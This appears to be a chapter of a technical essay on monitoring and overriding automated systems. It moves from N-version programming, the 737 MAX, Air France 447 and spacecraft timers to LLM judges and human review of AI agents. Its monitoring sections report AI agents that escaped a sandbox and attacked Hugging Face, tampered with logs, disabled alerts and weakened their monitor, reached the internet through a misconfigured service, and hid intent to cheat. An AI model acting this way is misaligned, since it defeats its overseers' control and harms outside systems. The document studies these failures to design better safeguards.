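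About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three radar echoes lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these values. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

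The experiment used one problem and short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. It counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong results, which a comparison would detect. But the final output was a yes or no, so two programs that both got it wrong would always agree. Knight and Leveson conclude that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they do not conclude that the method is useless.

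Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language-model agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

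Using agents from different companies did not eliminate shared failures. Of 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. A model from one company may therefore share the errors of another company's model that it is meant to check.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. Their figures suggest that voting mainly removed failures that the programs did not share. In each of the three programming languages, exactly 419 inputs caused more than one program to fail. If the same 18 of the 48 programs fail on all 419 inputs, a random group of three contains at least two of the 18 about 31 per cent of the time, which gives the reported average of 131 failures. A single random program would average 157 shared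 failures and 230 others, so voting would have removed nearly all of the 230 but only a sixth of the 157.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot establish independence where it matters most. To show by testing alone that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need at least a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. They have to use the design to argue for independence instead, by tracing what the system and its monitor have in common.

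### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle became too high with the flaps up and the autopilot off, a function called MCAS moved the tail surface to lower the nose. MCAS used only one of the sensors on any given flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down more than 20 times, while the pilots kept raising it until they lost control. In March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

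The pilots were supposed to notice a malfunction and switch off the electric trim, but the same sensor also affected what they saw and felt. It set off a false stall warning and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have been more useful, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

Boeing's corrected software compares the sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, but that isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

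Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that use disagreement in the same way. On the Airbus A310, two different programs calculated the positions of the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when their results differed.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000. Comparing them then makes the function unavailable on about one flight in 50,000, twice as often as with a single sensor. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in 10 billion. If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, such as ice, both fail on about one flight in 10 million. That is a hundred times less often than a single sensor fails, but a thousand times more often than if the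 failures were independent.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Disconnecting a function works when the system can manage without it. A vehicle heading for an obstacle needs something else to take over, which run-time assurance provides. The design has three parts: a complex controller that does the normal work, a simpler one that only has to keep the system safe, and a switch between them. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument depends on the other two parts.

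1. Engineers define the states that must never occur, such as the vehicle touching an obstacle.
2. They build the simple controller and verify from which states it can still prevent this. For a vehicle, the simple controller may do nothing except brake in a straight line.
3. At each check, the switch works out the worst state that the complex controller could reach before the next check. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the complex one stays in charge.
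4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once. It gives control back only when the system is well inside the recoverable region, so that the two don't alternate rapidly.

Because of the third step, the switch has to happen before anything goes wrong. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.5 seconds between the command and the start of braking, covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking. The switch must therefore happen at least 26.25 metres before the obstacle.

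The vehicle also moves between checks. At a steady speed this adds 1.5 metres if the switch checks every tenth of a second, and 15 metres if it checks once a second. A faulty complex controller might be accelerating the vehicle, so the switch has to allow for that too.

| Time between checks | Distance needed at a steady 15 m/s | Distance needed if the vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² until it brakes |
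|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 27.75 m | 33.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 33.75 m | 43.5 m |
| 1 s | 41.25 m | 57.6 m |

The calculation also gives a speed limit. If the switch's sensor can detect obstacles only 20 metres ahead and checks every tenth of a second, a vehicle travelling at a steady speed must stay below about 12.3 m/s.

All these distances depend on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels between checks. If the switch acted at 26.25 metres, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s. The engineers can assume the worst surface, which makes the vehicle brake early on dry days, or measure the grip and risk a wrong measurement.

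Even when the simple controller has been verified, the switch can share the complex controller's errors. If both get obstacle positions from the same image-recognition software, neither will detect an obstacle that the software misses, and the switch will calculate a safe distance to the wrong object. The Cruise car's collision detector had this weakness when it relied on the car's own tracking data. A separate laser range-finder that measures only the distance to the nearest solid surface would be cruder but much better for this purpose.

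The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System mentioned earlier, in F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment, it takes over from a pilot who has passed out or lost track of the ground, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up sharply. The pilot is the complex controller, and the automatic roll and pull-up is the simple one.

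The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to hinder the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. This order explains why the system waits so long to intervene. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. The 2016 recovery is unusually direct evidence that a monitor can work, since an unconscious pilot in a dive is unlikely to recover alone. However, a count of saves does not show what share of dangerous dives the system catches. The system also depends on the aircraft's estimate of its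 own position and on a map, so an error in either could cause it to err.

The builder of an agent that works on files can use the same principle. If a separate program moves deleted files to a store that the agent can't reach and keeps them for 30 days, a monitor has 30 days to detect a bad deletion. With this safeguard, the agent described earlier that deleted an experiment would have done no lasting harm. A payment or a published message has no such period, so the monitor has to check it before the agent sends it.

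### Models that judge agents

A switch needs a rule that separates safe from unsafe, and nobody can write one for most of an agent's work, so developers use a second language model as the monitor. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models in this role on TRAVERSE, their hand-labelled benchmark of agent runs. Each model read a finished run and either identified the step with the first mistake or reported that there were none.

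They also used the F1 score to measure whether a judge could at least tell that a run contained a mistake. This score combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags). The last row gives the score of an alarm that flags every run, calculated from the make-up of the benchmark.

| | Software repair | Terminal work | Biology |
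|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step found, best judge | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Exact step found, worst judge | 7.2% | 22.7% | 36.8% |
| Within three steps, best judge | 48.7% | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| Mistake detected (F1), best judge | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| Mistake detected (F1), alarm that is always on | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

The judges did best on the biology runs, which are much shorter. In software and terminal work, they often picked a step close to the right one, which could save a person some reading. But even the best judges detected errors in those two fields only slightly better than a monitor that always raises an alarm.

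The individual judges made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 per cent of the software runs with a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55 per cent of those without one. If only one run in ten contained a mistake, 14 per cent of its flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17 per cent of the software runs without a mistake but missed 68 per cent of those with one. Newer models may do better, although the largest open models among these six did no better than the others.

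Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, to judge each step. They first trained it on explanations that another model had written to match the labels, then rewarded it when its own judgments agreed with the labels. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from calling every step correct. Averaging the shares of good and bad steps that it labels correctly would give it half marks for doing so. On failed runs they multiplied the two shares instead, so calling every step correct earns nothing for that part of the reward.

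Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger judges in a test on 258 runs outside its training data. It also worked on the biology runs, although its training contained no biology. The researchers then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | Scout chooses |
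|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

On biology tasks, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent. The largest gain, 8.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, is also the least certain, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks and the gain amounts to seven or eight of them. In software repair, another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8 per cent with a single attempt, only 1.2 points below the result with Scout.

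Choosing the best of several attempts also differs from monitoring a single run. It assumes that the rejected attempts did no damage, which is true in a test environment but not on a company's servers. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout to interrupt runs in progress, but they report no tests of this.

Scout may also miss unsafe actions because its labels do not flag them. In the team's safety audit, the labels marked 54 per cent of the unsafe actions as correct. A model trained to reproduce these labels learns to pass such actions, and a test against the same labels would count that as a success. A builder who worries about deleted data needs a separate check for deletions, however well the judge scores.

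A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, as well as the actions themselves. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often state plainly in this reasoning that they intend to cheat on a task. But when OpenAI penalized a model for such thoughts during training, most of the cheating continued and the model hid its intent. Training against a monitor can therefore create a common-cause error, because the model learns to produce reasoning that the monitor misses. OpenAI recommends against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, so that monitors can still use it.

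### How developers monitored their agents in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI gave the most detailed account so far of a monitoring system in use, one that covers its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, and no real case had reached the highest severity level in five months and tens of millions of runs.

That clean record is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the places where the monitor was switched on. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity tests where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

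OpenAI then expanded the system and described the new version on 29 October. The following summary draws on Diario TI and on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Stage | What it examines | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes (small, cheap classifiers) | Patterns in the model's internal activity | On most traffic, as a first screening |
| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | On everything the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest |
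| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history; it can also run code | When the reviewer flags something |
| Automated investigation | The transcript, compared with network logs and other records | On sensitive work, before it alerts a person |

The reviewer checks training runs of the most advanced models and internal coding work directly, without the probes. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier history, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

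The network logs are the most independent source in this arrangement because they record a connection whether or not the agent mentions it, whereas a transcript contains the agent's own account of what it did.

OpenAI can use the random sample to learn what the probes miss, but the sample offers little protection. Any single event that the probes miss has only a 5 per cent chance of being sampled, so a behaviour would have to occur 45 times to have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer at least once.

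To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the July incident with the monitors on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face in the real incident. Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. A replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because the developers built the monitors knowing what had happened.

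A case from September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model in training that exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, while the run was still going. An 18-minute response is quick compared with an attack that takes 30 hours, but it would be far too slow to stop a database from being deleted.

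If an action takes effect at once, the monitor has to check it before the system carries it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a monitor that examines each proposed action and pauses the run for human review if the action looks harmful. According to The Indian Express, METR found that a harmful action can still get through if it falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or escapes detection, or if a reviewer wrongly approves it.

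Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool use soon becomes impractical for a company such as a bank. The records are also scattered among suppliers who don't share them. They recommend detailed logs and heavy monitoring for high-stakes work, such as compliance checks on loans, and much less for an agent that summarises meetings.

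Checking in stages also reduces the computing needed for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags. In a hypothetical system, if the light check uses 0.5 per cent of the agent's computing and sends 2 per cent of the traffic to a reviewer that would use 20 per cent to check all of it, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.9 per cent.

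This saving increases the number of missed problems. If the light check catches 90 per cent of problems and the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of those it receives, the pair catches 72 per cent. Adding another stage in series can only lower this figure, whereas adding a second monitor that sees all the traffic can raise it. Later stages mainly reduce the number of false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

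Finding problems afterwards is expensive too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised actions by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

A monitor needs a clear definition of what the agent is allowed to do. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He pointed to an OpenAI agent assigned to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website refused it access by one route, it tried another. If the instruction were "gather public data", a monitor could reasonably classify the second attempt as persistence, but ordinary software could detect it as a violation if the instruction were "use these three pages, do not log in, and stop if a site refuses access".

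Arora also expects current monitors to miss slow attempts that never look dramatic and agents that use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. A running count of refused requests would help detect the slow attempts, much as the cumulative sum adds up small sensor errors. Tool misuse is harder to detect because the same command may be right in one task and wrong in another, so the permission has to specify the purpose as well as the tool.

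A monitor that reads one agent at a time can also miss an attack spread across many agents. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and according to Arora none looked suspicious individually. To catch such an attack, someone has to watch what the agents send each other and what they do in total, such as the total number of connections they make to one outside server.

### Keeping the monitor out of reach

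About one in five of the agents in the July attack tried to tamper with the records of their activity, according to The Indian Express. A monitor that reads records the agent can edit depends on the agent for its evidence, so there is a common-cause error even if the monitor's judgment is perfect. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its system for monitoring them (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

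The system must not be able to tamper with its monitor. An agent's account should have no permission to change the monitor's code, settings or alert list, and each log entry should go straight to a store where the agent can't alter or delete it. This is harder to ensure when agents write a company's software, because the monitor is software too. A person should approve every change to the monitor, and a separate machine should raise an alarm if the monitor's heartbeat signal stops.

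## Giving a person the job of watching

Most of the monitors described so far pass what they flag to a person. OpenAI's system alerts a security team, and METR's system pauses the run until a reviewer has looked at the action. That person has to stay attentive to a system that is nearly always right, which people do badly even when they try hard.

### Watching for something rare

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, using a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. About a dozen times in each half hour it jumped a double step, and the watcher had to report the jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. An interruption such as a telephone call could restore it for a while.

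Mackworth's signal always looked the same and came about once in 150 steps. A person supervising a reliable system may wait days for a fault, and the fault may look like normal work.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited such experiments to claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That goes further than Mackworth's figures, which show only a decline, but her main argument doesn't depend on it. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't, and automation makes both jobs harder.

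Manual skill fades without practice. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the bad readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to offset.

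Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". She was writing about industrial plants and flight decks and reported no experiment of her own. The same difficulty arises when a person reviews code that an agent wrote in seconds.

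Researchers describe two habits that make people worse at monitoring. Complacency means checking less because the system has been reliable. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. The *Royal Majesty* officer who reported a buoy he hadn't seen is a plausible example of automation bias. It is also a common explanation for why Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

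### How many alerts one person can read

Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is bad. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the bad actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones. It raises

10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.02 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209

alerts a day, of which fewer than ten are real. The reviewer finds nothing wrong in about 21 alerts out of 22.

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 17 hours. One person working an eight-hour day without breaks has about two minutes and 20 seconds for each. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 95 per cent of the time, and would discover the mistakes only if a bad action caused visible damage.

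Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real monitor that checks commands from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of ordinary commands and misses 6.6 per cent of bad ones. A second stage re-examines what the first flags. The two stages together wrongly flag 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands but miss 17 per cent of bad ones.

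The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 actions. The last column assumes that a person spends four hours a day reading alerts and five minutes on each, so they can read 48 a day. It also assumes that they pick alerts at random and recognise every real one.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Bad actions missed by the monitor | Bad actions the person finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 209 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
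| Anthropic's first stage alone | 858 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's two stages | 48 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

The reviewer catches the most bad actions when using the monitor that misses the most, because it raises few enough alerts for the reviewer to read them all. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In Claude Code, the second stage also blocks the command, and calls in a person only after repeated blocks.

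### Air France 447

A crew can notice a problem at once and still fail to understand it. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were cruising at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected and one co-pilot took the controls.

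| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying pilot takes over and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| Under 1 min | The aircraft leaves its flight envelope |
| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays agree again |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
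| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The crew could tell from the disconnection warning that the autopilot had stopped, but not why. No message clearly stated that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots where to point the nose, vanished and came back several times, and was indicating slightly nose-up when the stall warning began.

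In a stall, the wings lose lift because the angle of attack is too high, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The flying pilot mostly kept raising it. The BEA infers from his words and his use of the controls that he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He had learned that shaking could be a sign of excessive speed or a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Its computers normally prevent stalls, but they had dropped this protection when the airspeed readings disagreed.

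The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning needed a valid angle, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The two co-pilots had nearly 9,500 flying hours between them, but neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The captain had not seen how the trouble began, and when he returned, neither co-pilot could explain it to him.

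### People supervising AI agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on how people oversee AI uses artificial tasks instead of observing real work. Companies that sell agents have data on real work, but they also have a financial interest in what that data shows.

**Approving each action.** By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove they approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one command in 1,000 were bad. It is more telling that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to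 often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

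Adding the people to the automated check would have helped very little. The people caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through, and together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent. If the people and the check had missed commands independently, the people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

These results favour the product that Anthropic was promoting. The testers had no projects to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, and testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. But even if the true rate of catching dangerous commands were several times higher, people would still approve most of them.

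In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. That share rises to over 40 per cent with experience, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the findings. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in about 9 per cent of its turns, up from 5 per cent, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

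Experienced users may be replacing routine approval with closer watching. They may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because interrupting is the only way to stop the agent once they have switched off approvals. The counts don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

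**Checking finished work.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that violated one of the requirements but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking.

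| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

People who had not followed this route fixed two further defects. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

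Programming skill helped people fix defects. Beginners fixed 2 of 12 and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which makes it harder to treat the habits of experienced Claude Code users as evidence of good supervision.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who returned to an agent's completed web research and judged whether its answer was right. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both this display and the ordinary one. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

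The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But with the new display, their confidence in those wrong judgments rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since they also appeared beside requirements that the agent had wrongly assessed as met.

### Approving, interrupting or sampling

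An operator can have a person approve each action, watch the run and interrupt it, or review a sample afterwards. The costs below are based on the same 10,000 actions a day, ten of them bad.

| Choice | What it costs | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Almost 28 hours a day at ten seconds an action, while the agent waits | Stops harm before it happens, if the person really reads the request |
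| Watch and interrupt | A person's continuous attention | Stops harm that develops more slowly than the person reacts |
| Review 100 random actions afterwards | About eight hours at five minutes each | Has a 10 per cent chance of including any bad action, but can reveal common problems |

Watching also reduces the benefit of having an agent. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that close supervision turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Reviewing only the output takes less effort, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it doesn't catch errors reliably and that people need to supervise during the run.

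Combining these methods is usually better than using any one alone. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, a person can spend ten minutes on each in three hours and 20 minutes. An automatic monitor can check the rest, and reviewing a small sample of those can show what kinds of mistake the monitor misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, despite its results on approvals.

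Supervision has probably become nominal when:

- approvals arrive faster than anybody could read the requests;
- people reject risky requests no more often than routine ones;
- rejections become rarer as a session goes on;
- supervisors grant blanket permissions to avoid being asked;
- the log is complete, but the person who filled it in can't explain the last unusual entry.

Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are. Supervisors' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they missed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found it almost as high after missed defects as after fixed ones.

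### What restores part of the performance

People can be useful supervisors even when their average results are poor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. One participant in the programming study noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so the participant wrote a test for it and found the defect.

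Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants did not check more often, but when they checked, they recognised defects more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

After Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process themselves for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses, because no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. Her last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

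Changing the watcher every half hour would avoid the later part of the decline that Mackworth measured. But if a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand the situation, catching up would take at least half the shift. Overlapping shifts would help, but would mean paying two people for part of the time.

**Seeded test alerts.** A team can mix alerts about fake problems with the real ones so that reviewers have something to find. In the earlier example, ten seeded alerts a day would raise the share of alerts worth finding from one in 22 to about one in 11 and add 50 minutes of reading. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Test alerts should not cause this loss of trust if the system keeps working normally and the team tells reviewers afterwards which alerts were tests.

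The tests may have to be frequent. In the programming study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

**Better displays.** The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study cut the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds, which would let a reviewer get through more alerts. The crew of Flight 447 had no direct reading of the angle of attack, so when the stall warning stopped, their instruments didn't show that the angle was still above 35 degrees. The BEA asked regulators to consider a cockpit display of the angle.

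## Stopping the system, handing over control and limiting the run

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. Operators can stop a system, put it in a safe state, undo what it did or hand control to someone else. They can also give the system permissions that expire unless renewed.

### When each override fails

| Override | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cutting the power to a robot arm | Stopping is itself dangerous, or the harm continues afterwards |
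| Go to a safe state | A driverless car brakes and stays put | No safe state exists, or the system needs the faulty part to reach it |
| Undo | Restoring yesterday's files | The effects have left the system, or the restored version has the same fault |
| Hand over | An autopilot returns control to the pilot | The person taking over isn't ready |
| Expire unless renewed | An access key that lapses after an hour | A script renews it without anyone looking, or it lapses at a bad moment |

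Stopping a system is enough only if doing so also ends the harm. Switching off a trading program, for example, leaves its owner holding everything the program bought.

Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft in flight must keep flying until it lands, and a spacecraft that stops controlling its temperature and orientation may not survive. For these systems, designers settle for a reduced mode that keeps the essential functions going while people look for the cause of a fault. NASA calls this "safing" and treats it as a general-purpose response to faults. For vehicles, the verified simple controller described earlier does a similar job.

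A handover takes time. If an operator needs two minutes to understand the situation and the vehicle will hit something in ten seconds, the vehicle has to brake before handing over. Air France 447's autopilot handed control at once to pilots who did not yet know what was wrong.

Most of these overrides also depend on a working communication link when a person triggers them remotely, so a stop command fails if the link is down. With a permission that expires, the system stops if it receives no renewal signal.

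Suppose the depot vehicle's permission lasts five minutes and the control room renews it every minute. If the link fails, the vehicle travels at most about 420 metres at 5 km/h before it parks. A permission of just over a minute would cut that to about 85 metres, but a single lost message would then interrupt the patrol.

### The spacecraft command-loss timer

Spacecraft carry an override of this kind, called a command-loss timer. It works like a watchdog timer, except that commands from Earth reset it. If no command arrives before the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as broken and responds without instructions from Earth, for example by switching to a backup radio or entering a safe mode.

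The timer can't distinguish a broken receiver from a period when controllers had nothing to send, so they send some commands only to reset it. In December 2009 they sent seven resets to Voyager 2, whose receivers have had faults since 1978. They spaced the resets five minutes apart and varied the frequency slightly, and the probe received three of them.

Engineers also have to decide what the spacecraft should do if it never regains contact. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes a stored sequence that would keep the probe operating if it could no longer receive commands.

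Some corrections run on a fixed schedule. In 2023, planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. Universe Today reported that the probe would next realign itself on 15 October, as it does several times a year. This schedule limited how long the error could last, even if no one reached the probe before then.

A command-loss timer can share a fault with the system it protects. According to NASA, one central computer typically keeps the time, interprets commands and manages fault protection. A clock error like the one suspected on Deep Impact could therefore disable the timer too.

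For a language-model agent, the equivalent is an access key with an expiry time that the service enforces and the agent can't extend. A person should renew the key only after looking at the run. A script that renews it automatically is no better than a background program that keeps resetting a watchdog.

### What a delay costs: Knight Capital

A simple estimate of the harm from an error is

damage = harm per minute × (detection delay + decision time + stopping time).

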